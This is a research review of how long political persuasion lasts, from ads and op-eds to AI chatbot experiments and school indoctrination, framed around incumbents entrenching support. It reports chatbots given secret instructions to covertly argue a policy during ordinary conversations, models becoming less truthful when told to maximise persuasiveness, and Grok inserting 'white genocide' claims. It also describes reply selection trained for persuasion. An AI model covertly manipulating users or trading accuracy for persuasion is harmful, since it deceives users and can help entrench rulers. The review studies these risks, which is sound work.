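Political messages seem to keep more of their effect outside elections. Across Coppock's 18 experiments, most of them with paid online volunteers, an average of 44% of the initial effect remained after about ten days. Retention varied widely. Research evidence on whether capital punishment deters crime kept 93% of its effect. Describing gun control as a matter of public safety or of individual rights had a large initial effect, but none of it remained at the second survey.

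Coppock explains the difference with a simple model in which a person's answer to a survey question is a weighted sum of considerations:

answer = *w*₁*c*₁ + *w*₂*c*₂ + …

Each *c* is a consideration, such as public safety, and each *w* is the weight the person gives it. Framing raises the weight of a consideration the person already has. In Coppock's example, a frame raises a weight from 0.5 to 0.8, and the weight later falls to 0.6, so a third of the effect remains. Information adds a new consideration, whose weight might start at 0.3 and fall to 0.2, so two-thirds of the effect remains. Coppock chose these numbers to illustrate the theory, so they are not evidence for it.

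The evidence comes from sorting the experiments by how long the theory predicts each effect will last. Retention was 58% for the experiments that relied mainly on information, 34% for the middle group and 18% for those that mostly made existing ideas more prominent. Coppock registered ten of the predictions in advance, but already knew from an earlier study that one of the information effects had lasted ten days. Other researchers could reasonably sort the experiments differently. Still, the strength of the initial effect did not predict how well it lasted, so initial strength alone doesn't explain the pattern.

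One of the 18 experiments, from *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion* (Coppock, Ekins and Kirby, 2018), included a third survey. Most of the experiment's 3,567 participants received one of five opinion articles to read. The articles moved readers by about half a point on a seven-point scale. After ten days 52% of that effect remained, and after 30 days 50% did, so almost all of the fading happened in the first ten days. If effects usually fade this way, a small part of them could last a long time, but a month is too short to show whether that part becomes self-sustaining support.

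The longest-lasting campaign effect comes from Barack Obama's re-election campaign. In early 2012, its volunteers attempted about 350,000 calls in 19 states and completed about 55,000, using talking points about jobs, wages and taxes. Nickerson's *Persuasion and Persistence* reports that a completed call raised Obama's share of the vote against Mitt Romney by 5.3 points two to five days later and by 5.0 points six to ten weeks later. Among people who answered the later survey, the initial effect was 6.1 points, so 81% of it remained. Comparing them with the full original sample would have overstated retention at 94% because some people dropped out between surveys.

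The 81% retention estimate is very uncertain. The number of respondents fell from 18,557 to 2,575, and a recorded voice replaced the live interviewers. With a standard error of 31 points, retention could plausibly have been as low as 20% or as high as 100%. A survey 12 to 16 weeks after the calls found no effect, but that estimate had a standard error of about four points, so the survey could have missed a modest effect. The effect of the calls probably lasted longer than that of the Texas advertisements, but these figures don't show when it ended.

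### One message or three

Rulers usually repeat their messages. *Repeated Messaging Increases the Durability of Political Persuasion* is the most direct test of what repetition adds. The study followed 2,588 people through five surveys about climate change. Some received one persuasive message and others received three, spaced either two days or a week apart. The surveys continued for up to ten weeks after the first message.

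A week after treatment, people who had received one message retained 32% of the initial effect, and those who had received three retained 83%. But three messages initially moved people no further than one. If both treatments moved opinion by ten points, 3.2 points would remain a week after one message and 8.3 points a week after three. By eight weeks the difference had disappeared, and only 6% to 8% of people remained persuaded. That last figure is a share of people, so it isn't directly comparable with the 32% and 83%.

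In this experiment, repeating the message did not win over enough of the people who had resisted it at first to raise total persuasion, which matters as much as the fading. Repetition seems to have helped people hold on to a change they had already made, but only temporarily, so it did not produce self-sustaining support. It could still make maintained support easier to keep up, because an incumbent who can count on 83% retention after a week has less support to win back with the next message.

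How far this applies to real propaganda is uncertain. The longest course in the experiment took two weeks, whereas a state broadcaster can repeat its messages for decades. Climate messages may also have small effects to begin with, which would leave little to retain. *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages* (Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2026) tested ten well-known messages on 13,544 people. Six clearly shifted several attitudes, by one to four points.

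In an experiment described in Communication Currents, people read either one news article or several that presented an issue in the same way. The effect of a single article had disappeared after six weeks, while repeated articles still influenced opinion four weeks after the last one. This is compatible with the climate study, in which the benefit of repetition had disappeared by the eighth week.

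Repetition may also put some people off. The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health describes a study in which people with an unfavourable view of scientific authority found repeated climate messages increasingly tiring and became less likely to support action on climate change. The study that tested one and three messages found no backlash and no difference between supporters of different parties. Both results could be right, because supporters of the same party can have different attitudes to science.

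Knowing whether small effects build up over years would be more useful, but an experiment may never show this. In *Dynamic Persuasion*, Baum, Berinsky and colleagues (2025) tested articles and video clips from Fox News and MSNBC and found that some effects lasted more than a week. They concluded that measuring how such effects accumulate would take unrealistically large samples.

### Conversations about prejudice

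The effects of some conversations have lasted longer than those of most campaign messages. For *Durably reducing transphobia*, Broockman and Kalla (2016) sent canvassers to homes in South Florida for conversations of about ten minutes that encouraged voters to see things from other people's point of view. According to The Monkey Cage's *How do you soften attitudes about transgender people* (2016), 56 canvassers visited 501 voters, and the reduction in prejudice against transgender people lasted at least three months. The comparison group talked about recycling (Retraction Watch, *Science advances incrementally*, 2016), so an ordinary friendly visit can't account for the difference.

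The journal *Science* had earlier retracted a similar study of conversations about same-sex marriage, after Broockman and Kalla helped uncover that its data were fraudulent. Their own experiment is much stronger evidence, but Broockman told Inverse that they had no data beyond three months. Talking face to face can't fully explain their result, because they also found that doorstep visits rarely changed votes in general elections. The method may have worked because voters told stories from their own lives and did much of the thinking themselves. It was also labour-intensive, with one canvasser for every nine voters, which is partly why researchers want to know whether conversations with AI can have lasting effects.

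### Why the effects fade

The simplest explanation is that people forget the messages. Hill and colleagues distinguish two ways of forming an opinion. Some people update an overall impression as they take in a message, and can keep it after they forget the details. Others form an opinion only when asked, from whatever they can remember, so a message stops affecting their opinion once they forget it. Hill and colleagues think the second way is more common because few people think hard about political messages. In their data, the least educated voters responded most strongly to presidential advertising, but the effect on them also faded fastest. Gerber and colleagues likewise think the Texas advertisements only brought certain ideas to mind for a while.

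Kalla and Broockman put more weight on competing messages and party loyalty. As an election approaches, voters hear from both sides and are reminded which party they belong to. Competition can't be the full explanation, since persuasion worked in hard-fought ballot measure campaigns. A party label gives people a position to return to, and their surroundings may also pull them back. Nickerson expects voters who drift away from a candidate to return to the friends and media that first led them to support that candidate.

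If messages fade because people simply forget them, censoring rivals won't make an incumbent's message last, and the incumbent will have to keep repeating it. But if they fade because other voices pull people back, censorship could make the same message last much longer. Nearly all of these experiments took place in a country with a free press and an active opposition, so they may underestimate how much of a message's effect lasts under a ruler who faces neither.

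Fading can also help an incumbent by weakening the effect of bad news. Hill and colleagues cite two studies which found that reports of American casualties in Iraq reduced support for the war, but that support recovered. One found that the effect lasted about 30 days, and the other suggests that it halved in about that time. So if a government survives the first few months after a scandal, many voters may no longer hold the scandal against it.

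## Does persuasion by AI last longer?

A conversation with an AI system changes opinions more than most political messages do, and part of the change can last for months. But the share that lasts is unremarkable, and more remains later mainly because the initial effect was larger. Nearly all the evidence comes from people researchers paid to discuss politics with a chatbot. When people could talk to a chatbot about whatever they liked, eight weeks of quiet attempts to persuade them had almost no effect on their opinions.

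### What one conversation can do

Some of the earliest results were about false beliefs. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had 2,190 people who believed in a conspiracy theory discuss it with OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, which answered with evidence tailored to each person. Their belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average.

The largest study of political opinions came a year later. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) instructed 19 models to persuade 76,977 British adults on 707 political issues. After conversations averaging nine minutes, agreement was 9.4 points higher on a 100-point scale than among people who had no persuasive conversation. In the same study, a 200-word message written by GPT-4.5 moved readers by 6.9 points, and a conversation with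 the same model moved people 3.6 points more.

The researchers also told the models to use particular strategies. Models told to imitate the canvassers whose doorstep conversations had reduced prejudice in Florida were less persuasive than models told only to be persuasive. The best strategy was to supply many facts, which raised the average effect from 8.3 points to 10.6 but also made the models less truthful. When a March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to do this, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The falsehoods were probably a by-product of making so many claims, because telling a model to invent information did not make it more persuasive.

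A rival could expose a persuader's false claims, but listeners seldom notice them on their own. In 2026 experiments comparing AI with expert humans, Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no relationship between how many of a persuader's claims were false and whether people felt the persuader had lied.

Voters in a presidential election are harder to move, perhaps because most already have a firm view of the candidates. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had more than 2,300 Americans talk for about six minutes in 2024 with chatbots that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Harris voters moved almost four points towards Trump on a 100-point scale, and Trump voters moved about 2.3 points towards Harris, according to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. A similar experiment on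 a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs produced effects of ten points or more, according to Vargiu and Nai's (2025) commentary *AI chatbots can persuade voters*.

Lin and colleagues repeated the experiment before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. People who talked to a chatbot supporting one of the two main candidates were six to ten points more likely to say they would vote for that candidate than people whose chatbot supported the other one. The chatbots pushed the two groups in opposite directions, so each chatbot accounts for only part of the difference. Evidence again made the chatbots more persuasive. In Canada, the one supporting Pierre Poilievre increased his share of intended votes by 7.2 points when it could use evidence and by 2.5 when it couldn't.

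An incumbent would gain little from chatbots if ordinary advertising worked just as well. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven newer models on 19,145 people and compared some of them with real campaign advertisements. The AI conversations added 20.3 percentage points to the share of people who wanted to make illegal immigrants eligible for in-state college tuition, while an advertisement added 13.5. On the minimum wage the figures were 13.6 and 5.9, but the 5.9 is an estimate from an earlier experiment because the advertisement failed to play. The advertisements lasted a minute at most, while the chatbots typically wrote more than 600 words, so the extra time may explain part of their advantage.

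Telling the models to rely on information did not make them more persuasive overall in these experiments. It made Claude and Grok somewhat more persuasive but nearly halved GPT-5's effect, so a method that works on one generation of models may fail on the next. Chen and colleagues measured opinions only immediately after the conversations, so it is unclear whether AI's advantage over advertising would have lasted a week.

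### How much is left later

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) provide the most detailed record of how the effects of AI persuasion fade, in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. Before their main experiment, they paid people to talk with a chatbot that either praised social media's effects on mental health or gave a balanced account of them. They then surveyed the same people six more times over about nine weeks. The table compares their results with those of the other experiments that contacted people again.

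| Experiment | Subject | Time since the conversation | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costello and colleagues | Conspiracy theories | 2 months | Nearly all |
| Velez and colleagues | Social media | 3 weeks | 58% |
| Velez and colleagues | Social media | About 9 weeks | 16% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | British policies | 1 month | 36% to 42% |
| Lin and colleagues | Harris and Trump | About 1 month | About a third |
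| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026: AI | British policies | 5 to 10 months | 14% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026: humans | British policies | 5 to 10 months | 5% |

The figure for Harris and Trump is less reliable than it looks. It relates how far each person's view moved during the conversation to how far it still was from their original view a month later. About 16% of participants did not return, and if they had all gone back to their original views, retention would be about a quarter. A direct comparison of the two randomly assigned groups also gives about a quarter, but that estimate is too imprecise to rule out that the effect had disappeared. Lin and colleagues did find that the pro-Harris chatbot still made people about three points more likely to intend to vote for her. The corresponding effect for Trump was practically zero.

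The longest follow-up is also imprecise. Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed 2,782 people again in September 2026, most of them about ten months after their conversations. AI's remaining effect was 1.9 points but could plausibly be from 0.4 to 3.3, so between 3% and 26% of its original effect could have lasted. The human persuaders' remaining effect of 0.4 points was indistinguishable from zero. AI therefore left a larger change, but we can't tell whether a larger share of its effect lasted. The researchers had not planned this survey when they registered the experiments.

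The effect on people's actions did not last as long as the effect on their opinions. In another of their experiments, people received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Talking to an AI system raised the average gift by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for talking to a professional fundraiser. When the same people received another £1 about four and a half months later, neither kind of conversation had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

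These retention figures suggest that the effect fades more slowly as time passes. If it kept losing 60% of its size every month, only 1% would be left after five months and practically nothing after ten, but the 2026 follow-up found 14%. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different models and different people, but the effects of the newspaper opinion articles that Coppock, Ekins and Kirby tested followed the same pattern.

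Those articles also help test whether persuasion by AI lasts longer. Their initial effect was equivalent to about eight points on a scale from 0 to 100, and half of it remained after 30 days. In the 2025 experiments, GPT-4o moved people by roughly nine points, and about 40% of that remained after a month. Both left a change of around four points. The issues and countries differed, but these results show no sign that the effect of an AI conversation lasts longer than that of a good article.

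Conspiracy theories are the exception, and it isn't clear why. Perhaps believers had never heard a detailed answer to the evidence they found most convincing, whereas voters hear both sides of a policy debate again soon after the conversation ends. If so, conversations with AI could cause a lasting drop in citizens' belief in a ruler's false claims, provided that citizens could reach an AI system that would dispute those claims.

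### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about baseball and sinus treatments, and users noticed at once. In their main experiment, Velez and colleagues tested what a chatbot could achieve by steering conversations more discreetly.

They built a chatbot service with web search, voice and image features, and invited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks, when people had become familiar with the service, the researchers randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups:

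- 1,422 people used a chatbot with secret instructions to argue against their existing view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everybody with no conditions.
- 1,106 people used the same chatbot without those instructions.
- 632 people also used the ordinary chatbot, but at the end they had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view of basic income.

The secret instructions told the chatbot to wait until a conversation touched on a topic like jobs, taxes or poverty. It could then add a sentence or two about basic income, at most once per conversation, but had to leave the remark out if it would seem out of place. The researchers paid people to have at least ten conversations a week but let them choose the subjects.

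Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations (a unit based on how widely people's answers vary), or about a twentieth of a point on a five-point scale. This effect barely passed the researchers' preregistered test of statistical significance. The single open conversation moved opinion by 0.36 standard deviations, or about half a point. The researchers also calculated the effects on an imaginary vote on a basic income of $1,500 a month. Hidden persuasion would shift the result by one percentage point, which is indistinguishable from zero, and the open conversation would shift it by 21 points.

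The hidden effect didn't clearly build up either, and weekly surveys detected no effect in any of the first seven weeks. Velez and colleagues had planned another survey four weeks after the end, but cancelled it because the effect was so small. We therefore don't know how much of the open conversation's much larger effect would have lasted.

### Why the open conversation did so much more

Both models could persuade people about basic income. In a separate paid experiment, a single conversation moved opinion by 0.56 standard deviations with one model and 0.82 with the other. So the explanation must lie in how people encountered the arguments.

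The chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of conversations. After five weeks, only a third of the group had seen a mention, so the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to everyone's home page. Even then, 40% of the group never saw a mention, and some mentions didn't argue the assigned side. Only about half of the group had a conversation in which the chatbot made the intended argument. If the whole effect came from these people, it averaged 0.068 standard deviations per person. Lack of exposure therefore explains a factor of two, leaving a fivefold difference unexplained.

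Fading probably explains some of the rest. The researchers measured the open conversation's effect as soon as it ended, but people might have read a hidden remark weeks before the survey. Among people who had given the chatbot an opening in the previous 24 hours, the estimated effect on those it reached was 0.14 standard deviations, about two-fifths of the open conversation's effect. When the researchers included openings from the whole previous week, the estimate was 0.087. This pattern fits an effect that wears off within days, although people chose when to talk about money or work, so those with recent openings may have differed in other ways.

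The hidden conversations also argued the case much more briefly, with about 54 words in sentences that named basic income in a typical conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. A person asking for help with a budget has little reason to think hard about a passing remark on welfare policy. The third of users whose habits gave the chatbot the most openings had 2.4 times as many persuasive conversations as the third with the fewest openings, but they were no easier to persuade.

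Some features of the experiment should have made hidden persuasion easier than usual. Few Americans have firm opinions about basic income, politicians of both parties have supported similar ideas, and the researchers paid people to keep talking. Other features made it harder. The instructions were deliberately restrained, the researchers hadn't trained the models to persuade, and participants knew they were in a study and might see persuasive material.

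*Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025) adds evidence that people are harder to influence when they use AI for their own purposes. Participants used chatbots to look up facts about British political issues and learned as much as people who used a search engine. In later experiments, the researchers told the chatbots to flatter or persuade, and people formed the same beliefs as those who used ordinary chatbots. The researchers also surveyed British voters a week after the 2024 general election and estimated that up to 13% may have used AI to find information relevant to their vote.

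Such conversations are still a small part of what people do with AI. Velez and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic for one week in September 2026, when about 0.5% of American conversations with its Claude models concerned elections or voting, and about 5.75% touched on politics, public policy or social issues of any kind. If the broader group were spread evenly across users, a person who had ten conversations a week would have about 30 of this kind a year. In practice, the people who discuss politics with a chatbot are probably those who already care about it most, and they tend to be the hardest to persuade.

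The field experiment is therefore strong evidence about a company that wants to influence its users without being caught, but weaker evidence about a government that has no need to hide. An autocrat could put a chatbot with an open political message in every school and workplace and make people talk to it. The 0.36 from the open conversation might be a better guide to that case than the 0.034. But those participants had volunteered for the study, and people forced to talk to a chatbot might not listen.

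### Weakening opinions and strengthening them

Opinion lock-in requires firm support, but an experiment with GPT-4 suggests that AI may be better at weakening people's confidence in their opinions than at strengthening it. GPT-4 either reinforced participants' views on an issue such as housing, immigration or the economy, challenged those views, or talked about something neutral. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports that the conversations reduced people's confidence in their beliefs for up to 21 days, but found no evidence that the AI could increase it.

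A later account by Sevi and Mekik, *AI Undermines Political Conviction More than It Reinforces It*, is more cautious. Among the 1,293 people who took both surveys, confidence fell by about four percentage points on average. Sevi and Mekik call the effects modest and conclude that GPT-4 reduced confidence more reliably than it increased it, which doesn't rule out some increases.

If this asymmetry is general, it hurts an incumbent whose rivals have similar AI systems, because they can unsettle the incumbent's supporters more easily than the incumbent can make those supporters loyal. An incumbent who was the only one with such systems could still use them to make opponents doubt their cause. That might stop people from organising, since few will risk arrest for a cause they doubt. But those doubts wouldn't necessarily make them loyal to the government, and a rival could still win them over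 after a deep recession.

The asymmetry may just reflect that people who are already confident have little room to become more so. GPT-4 is also several generations old. Chatbots can also strengthen political behaviour without changing what people think. In the American election experiment, Lin and colleagues found that a chatbot supporting people's preferred candidate barely changed their preferences, but it raised their stated likelihood of voting by two to three points on a 100-point scale, mostly among those not already certain to vote. That could help an incumbent who only needs existing supporters to turn out.

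### The case for stronger persuasion

Larger models persuade somewhat better. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that training a model with ten times as much computing power adds 1.6 points to its persuasive effect. Changes after initial training can matter more. Two versions of GPT-4o, released about seven months apart and apparently the same size, differed by 3.5 points.

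The researchers also tried to train for persuasion directly. They used more than 56,000 earlier conversations to teach a second model to predict how far a reply would shift somebody's opinion. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the best prediction. This increased the effect of freely available models by 2.3 points, from a baseline of 7.3, but added only 0.6 points for models that companies had already refined. Combining the best model, instructions and training would shift opinions by an estimated 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who disagreed at the start. Almost 30% of such a system's claims would be inaccurate.

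An opposition group with little money could get these gains too. With the same training, a version of Meta's Llama small enough to run on a laptop was as persuasive as the older GPT-4o.

All of this training aimed to change opinions immediately. A government or company with enough follow-up surveys could instead train a system to change the opinions people hold a month later, but existing experiments don't show how well that would work. *When Information Affects Attitudes* suggests one possible method. The study used a language model to identify which belief mattered most to a person's opinion on an issue, then showed the person a counterargument to either that belief or a related one the person hadn't mentioned. Countering the most important belief changed the opinion more, and the change lasted better over the following week.

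A companion that has known somebody for years could easily find such beliefs, and this possibility worries Amodei. Personal details added only 0.4 points in the 2025 experiments, but the models knew just a few facts about each person, such as their age, party and initial reasons. Velez and colleagues found that trust in their chatbot rose slightly over the first four weeks, from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale. Hidden persuasion seemed to work better on people who trusted the chatbot, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

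A chatbot could also renew the effect over a long relationship. Suppose each conversation moves a person by ten points and 40% of that remains a month later. If a monthly conversation only restored the original effect, the person would swing between four and ten points above their starting position. If each conversation added a full ten points to whatever remained, the peaks would approach 10 ÷ (1 − 0.4), or about 17 points. In both cases, the repeated conversations would maintain the person's support. Hackenburg and colleagues list the effect of repeated conversations as a question for future research. Repeating climate messages did not increase their initial effect, which makes the lower estimate more plausible for now.

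### The case for a ceiling

AI can only persuade people who pay attention, and better models don't make people interested in politics. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) predicts that most people will still follow little political news even when AI is everywhere, and that lasting changes in mass opinion will remain difficult to achieve. Hackenburg and colleagues, who measured the largest effects, share this doubt. They call people's willingness to sit through demanding political conversations a critical bottleneck, and add that there may be hard psychological limits to how far anyone can be persuaded.

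A chatbot that pushes harder to overcome this problem may lose its users' goodwill. People in the hidden-persuasion group were slightly more likely to think the chatbot was biased and trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it, although they did not use it less during the experiment. People who had the open conversation found it far more biased, but it still changed their minds. According to Nature Asia (2025), participants in the American, Canadian and Polish experiments also knew the AI would try to persuade them. Recognising persuasion evidently doesn't make people immune to it, at least in a single paid conversation. Over months, the greater risk for the persuader is probably that people will stop using the chatbot.

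Competing messages are the other obvious limit. Participants in these experiments normally heard only one side, from one chatbot. Vargiu and Nai point out that real voters face many contrasting messages and can ignore any of them. If voters talked to a pro-Harris chatbot one evening and a pro-Trump chatbot the next, much of the effect might cancel out.

An incumbent could weaken some of these limits by making sessions compulsory, which would guarantee attendance, and by censoring many of the competing voices. Neither would make people trust a chatbot they knew belonged to the government, and a captive audience might learn to give the answers the government wanted. The chatbot's records would then make the population look loyal, much as East Germany's election results did in May 1989.

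## When do taught beliefs last for decades?

The effect of a television advertisement can disappear within a week, and most of the effect of a conversation with AI is gone within a year. Yet beliefs learned in childhood can last a lifetime, and governments have used schools to instil such beliefs. Research on Germany and China suggests that this works, though often only on a minority of pupils. It also suggests that people can keep the values a regime taught them without staying loyal to its rulers.

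### Growing up under the Nazis

Few governments have tried as hard as Nazi Germany to shape what children believed. Teachers worked race into every subject. Voigtländer and Voth's *Taught to hate* (2015) reproduces a mathematics exercise in which pupils used the number of Jews living in Germany to calculate the percentage of "aliens". Children also had to join the Hitler Youth. Racial ideology filled 45 of the 105 pages in its official training handbook.

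*Nazi indoctrination and anti-Semitic beliefs in Germany* (Voigtländer and Voth, 2015) examines how much of this teaching survived, using surveys from 1996 and 2006 that asked Germans seven questions about Jews. It classifies respondents as committed antisemites if they gave extreme answers to three of the questions: whether Jews have too much influence in the world, share the blame for their own persecution, and exploit their status as victims for money. About 10% of Germans born in the 1930s met this definition, compared with about 3% of those born after 1950.

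Younger Germans are less antisemitic in general, so some of this gap may not be due to the Nazis. After adjusting for education and other differences, Voigtländer and Voth estimate that people born in the 1930s were 5.8 percentage points more likely than everyone else to be committed antisemites. The rate among everyone else was 3.6%. The difference falls to 3.9 points when the comparison group includes only other people born before 1950.

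People born in the 1920s spent more of their school years under the Nazis, so they should show the effect too. Their average views of Jews were about as negative. The women were also more likely to be committed antisemites, but the men were not, probably because many of the most fanatical had volunteered for the Waffen-SS and died. Fewer men of that age survived in places that had seen more antisemitic violence and denunciation, which supports this explanation.

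The effect lasted at least half a century, but about nine in ten people born in the 1930s were not committed antisemites when the surveys took place. Their average answer across all seven questions was roughly 3.5 on a scale from 1 to 7, slightly on the tolerant side of the midpoint. We can't calculate what share of people kept the beliefs they were taught, because there is no matching survey from 1945. These people had spent fifty years in countries that condemned what the Nazis had taught them, so a Nazi regime that survived might have kept far more of them convinced.

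Voigtländer and Voth think that schools and youth organisations were the main cause of the rise in antisemitism. They found that the rise was no larger in towns with more radio subscribers, cinema seats or Nazi party members per person. But this supports their explanation only by ruling out others, because Nazi schooling was the same everywhere and they had no towns without it for comparison. The explanation is also weaker for the youngest children, since a child born in 1936 had only about three years of school before the regime fell, and a child born in 1939 had hardly any. Voigtländer and Voth reply that children prefer their own ethnic group even before they start school, and that memoirs describe nationalist teaching at the age of five or six. Still, for the younger half of this group, parents or the experience of war may have mattered as much as teachers.

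Local history made a large difference. Between 1890 and 1912, several openly antisemitic parties stood for parliament, and in a few districts they won more than 40% of the vote. Voigtländer and Voth estimate that in towns where these parties had done 10 percentage points better, the share of committed antisemites was about 4.4 points higher among people born in the 1930s, but only 0.4 points higher among everybody else. The Nazis apparently strengthened a prejudice that many families already held, and made much less progress where it was rare.

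The effect also seems to have spread to people the Nazis never taught. In towns where the 1930s generation was unusually antisemitic, people born after 1945 were too, even those born after 1975. This holds even when Voigtländer and Voth allow for how the town voted before the First World War. Beliefs that parents pass on to their children can last without further effort from the state, much as self-sustaining support would.

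### China's new textbooks

China provides a cleaner test of how schools influence beliefs, because students only a year apart in the same province used different textbooks. Between 2004 and 2010, the government introduced a new politics curriculum for the last three years of school, with the stated aim of giving students a "correct worldview". Provinces adopted it in different years, each starting with the students entering senior high school that year. Older students kept the old textbooks and took a university entrance exam based on them.

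Cantoni, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Curriculum and ideology*, surveyed nearly 2,000 undergraduates at Peking University in 2013 and compared students who had used the old books with those who had used the new ones. Suppose trust in officials rose by five points from one school year to the next in a province that had just changed its books, and by one point between the same two school years in a province that hadn't. The new books would then account for four points of the rise. This method removes permanent differences between provinces and changes that affected a whole generation. About 94% of the students correctly identified the cover of the textbook their province should have given them.

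The new books covered the rule of law, China's own form of democracy and the importance of state-owned companies more than the old ones did. The word "election" appeared twice in the old politics textbooks and 120 times in the new ones. Students who had used the new books trusted government officials more and thought bribery was less common. They considered China more democratic, but were warier of free markets and of democracy without limits. These changes were modest, around 10% to 20% of a standard deviation. Trust in banks, foreign investors and people in general did not change, so the books hadn't made students more trusting overall.

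The government failed to achieve some of its other aims. The new books did not significantly change students' sense of national identity or their views of ethnic minorities. Support for protecting the environment fell slightly instead of rising, perhaps because students saw a conflict with economic growth.

Cantoni and colleagues tried to keep students from just repeating what they had learned for the exam by asking for opinions in a form that no exam used. The answers varied widely. Students most often rated their trust in local government three out of five, whichever textbooks they had used, but more of those who had used the new ones chose four. The effects were similar among science students, for whom the politics exam mattered much less.

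To compare textbooks with other kinds of persuasion, Cantoni and colleagues estimated what share of the students who would otherwise have rejected a view came to accept it. The median across all questions was 8%, and for more than a quarter of the questions it was above 20%. An earlier account of the research on the economics website VoxEU put the figure at around 20%. Similar estimates for Fox News range from 3% to 8%, but Cantoni and colleagues cite an estimate of 65% for an independent Russian television channel that urged viewers to reject the pro-government party.

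The evidence that students behaved differently is mixed. Those who had used the new books were less likely to own shares or bonds, which fits their greater suspicion of markets. They were not significantly more likely to vote, join political organisations or work with students from ethnic minorities. Cantoni and colleagues point out that students in Beijing had few opportunities for political activity. Using a survey of the wider Chinese population, they calculate that the increase in trust might make students 15% to 20% less likely to join a protest or refuse to pay taxes. That estimate assumes trust itself keeps people from protesting, which the survey can't show.

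The students had left school at most four years before the survey, so this study can't show whether the effects last for decades. However, students who had finished the new course earlier held much the same views as those who had just finished it.

### What East Germans expect from the state

Germany's division created a much longer experiment, in which East and West Germans lived under different systems for about 45 years and then under the same one. *Good bye Lenin (or not?)* (Alesina and Fuchs-Schuendeln, 2005) found that after reunification East Germans favoured redistribution and state intervention more than West Germans did, and that economic interests did not fully explain the difference. The difference was greatest among older people, who had lived under communism the longest.

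These views may not have come from teaching. NBER's *The Effects of Communism on Popular Preferences* (2006), a summary of the same research, notes that people may have become used to a state that took care of them. About a third of the gap existed because the East was poorer and gained more from redistribution. But East Germans were also more likely to think that social conditions, rather than individual effort, determine how well people do in life, as communist teachers had told them.

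Alesina and Fuchs-Schuendeln predicted that the difference between East and West Germans would disappear in one to two generations, or roughly 20 to 40 years. This now looks optimistic. In 1997, East Germans were 15 to 18 percentage points more likely than West Germans to want the state to be mainly responsible for the financial security of groups such as the sick, the old and the unemployed. The gaps narrowed by about four to six points by 2002, but most had narrowed little further when the same survey questions were asked again in 2017. If the gap over financial support for the sick kept closing at its 2002 to 2017 rate, it would last until about 2115.

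That date is useful only as a sign of how much convergence had slowed. Among people who answered all three surveys, the gap did not narrow significantly after 2002. Most of the later change happened because older people died and younger ones replaced them. Even Germans born in the 1990s were somewhat more likely to want an active state if their parents had lived in East Germany, although this difference was clear on only two of the five questions.

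### Why some teaching lasts

The three cases differ in how old the people were, how long they were exposed and how easily they could hear another point of view.

| Case | Age | Length of exposure | Rival sources | Time from exposure to latest survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nazi Germany | Childhood and youth | Up to 12 years | Very few | 61 years |
| Chinese textbooks | About 15 to 18 | 3 years | Censored internet | Up to 4 years |
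| East Germany | All ages | Up to 45 years | West German television | 27 years |

Beliefs probably last longer when people are taught them young, since Germans who were adults when Hitler took power were less antisemitic in old age than those who grew up under him. But youth isn't the whole explanation, because in East Germany the oldest people differed most from West Germans of the same age. Long exposure may make up for a later start. Even the Chinese students, who used their textbooks for three years, were exposed for far longer than people in any of the persuasion experiments that used advertisements or chatbots.

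A government doesn't seem to need complete control of information. Many East Germans watched West German television. The Chinese students could find other opinions online, and they knew the Communist Party had political reasons for choosing what they studied. It may be enough if no teacher presents the opposing case and pupils have to learn the official one well enough to write about it.

Teaching that conflicts with what families believe can backfire. During and after the First World War, some American states banned the German language from schools to make the children of German immigrants more American. Those children later married other Germans more often, gave their own children more German names, and were less likely to volunteer to fight in the Second World War. A government can therefore strengthen existing beliefs more easily than it can replace them, and schooling may work poorly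 for a government that takes over a hostile population.

### Lasting values and lasting loyalty

Opinion lock-in requires lasting loyalty to a particular ruler or party. Most of the German evidence concerns lasting values, such as beliefs about Jews or about what the state owes the poor. A rival can share those values and still want to replace the incumbent.

Foreign armies destroyed the Nazi regime, so its fall doesn't show whether Germans would have stayed loyal to it. The decades afterwards are more informative. Many people kept some of the beliefs they had grown up with, but the far-right National Democratic Party never won more than 4.3% of the vote in a federal election. West Germany's ban on openly Nazi parties may have hidden some remaining loyalty. Even so, former pupils of Nazi schools evidently lived and voted in a democracy for decades without restoring the regime.

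East Germany is a better test because its own citizens turned against their rulers in 1989. In *The Gendered Persistence of Authoritarian Indoctrination*, Elsayed, Hilbig and colleagues (2025) used a survey of about 5,000 East Germans from the months around the collapse. People born up to 1971 had completed about 12 years of East German schooling, and each later year of birth meant one year less. The researchers looked for a change in the trend of opinion at that cutoff. They found that each extra year of schooling made people less favourable to capitalism and reunification and more favourable to a reformed socialism, with effects of up to 6.7 percentage points. The schools had therefore succeeded in teaching socialism, but this did not save the government, because people could want socialism and also want different leaders.

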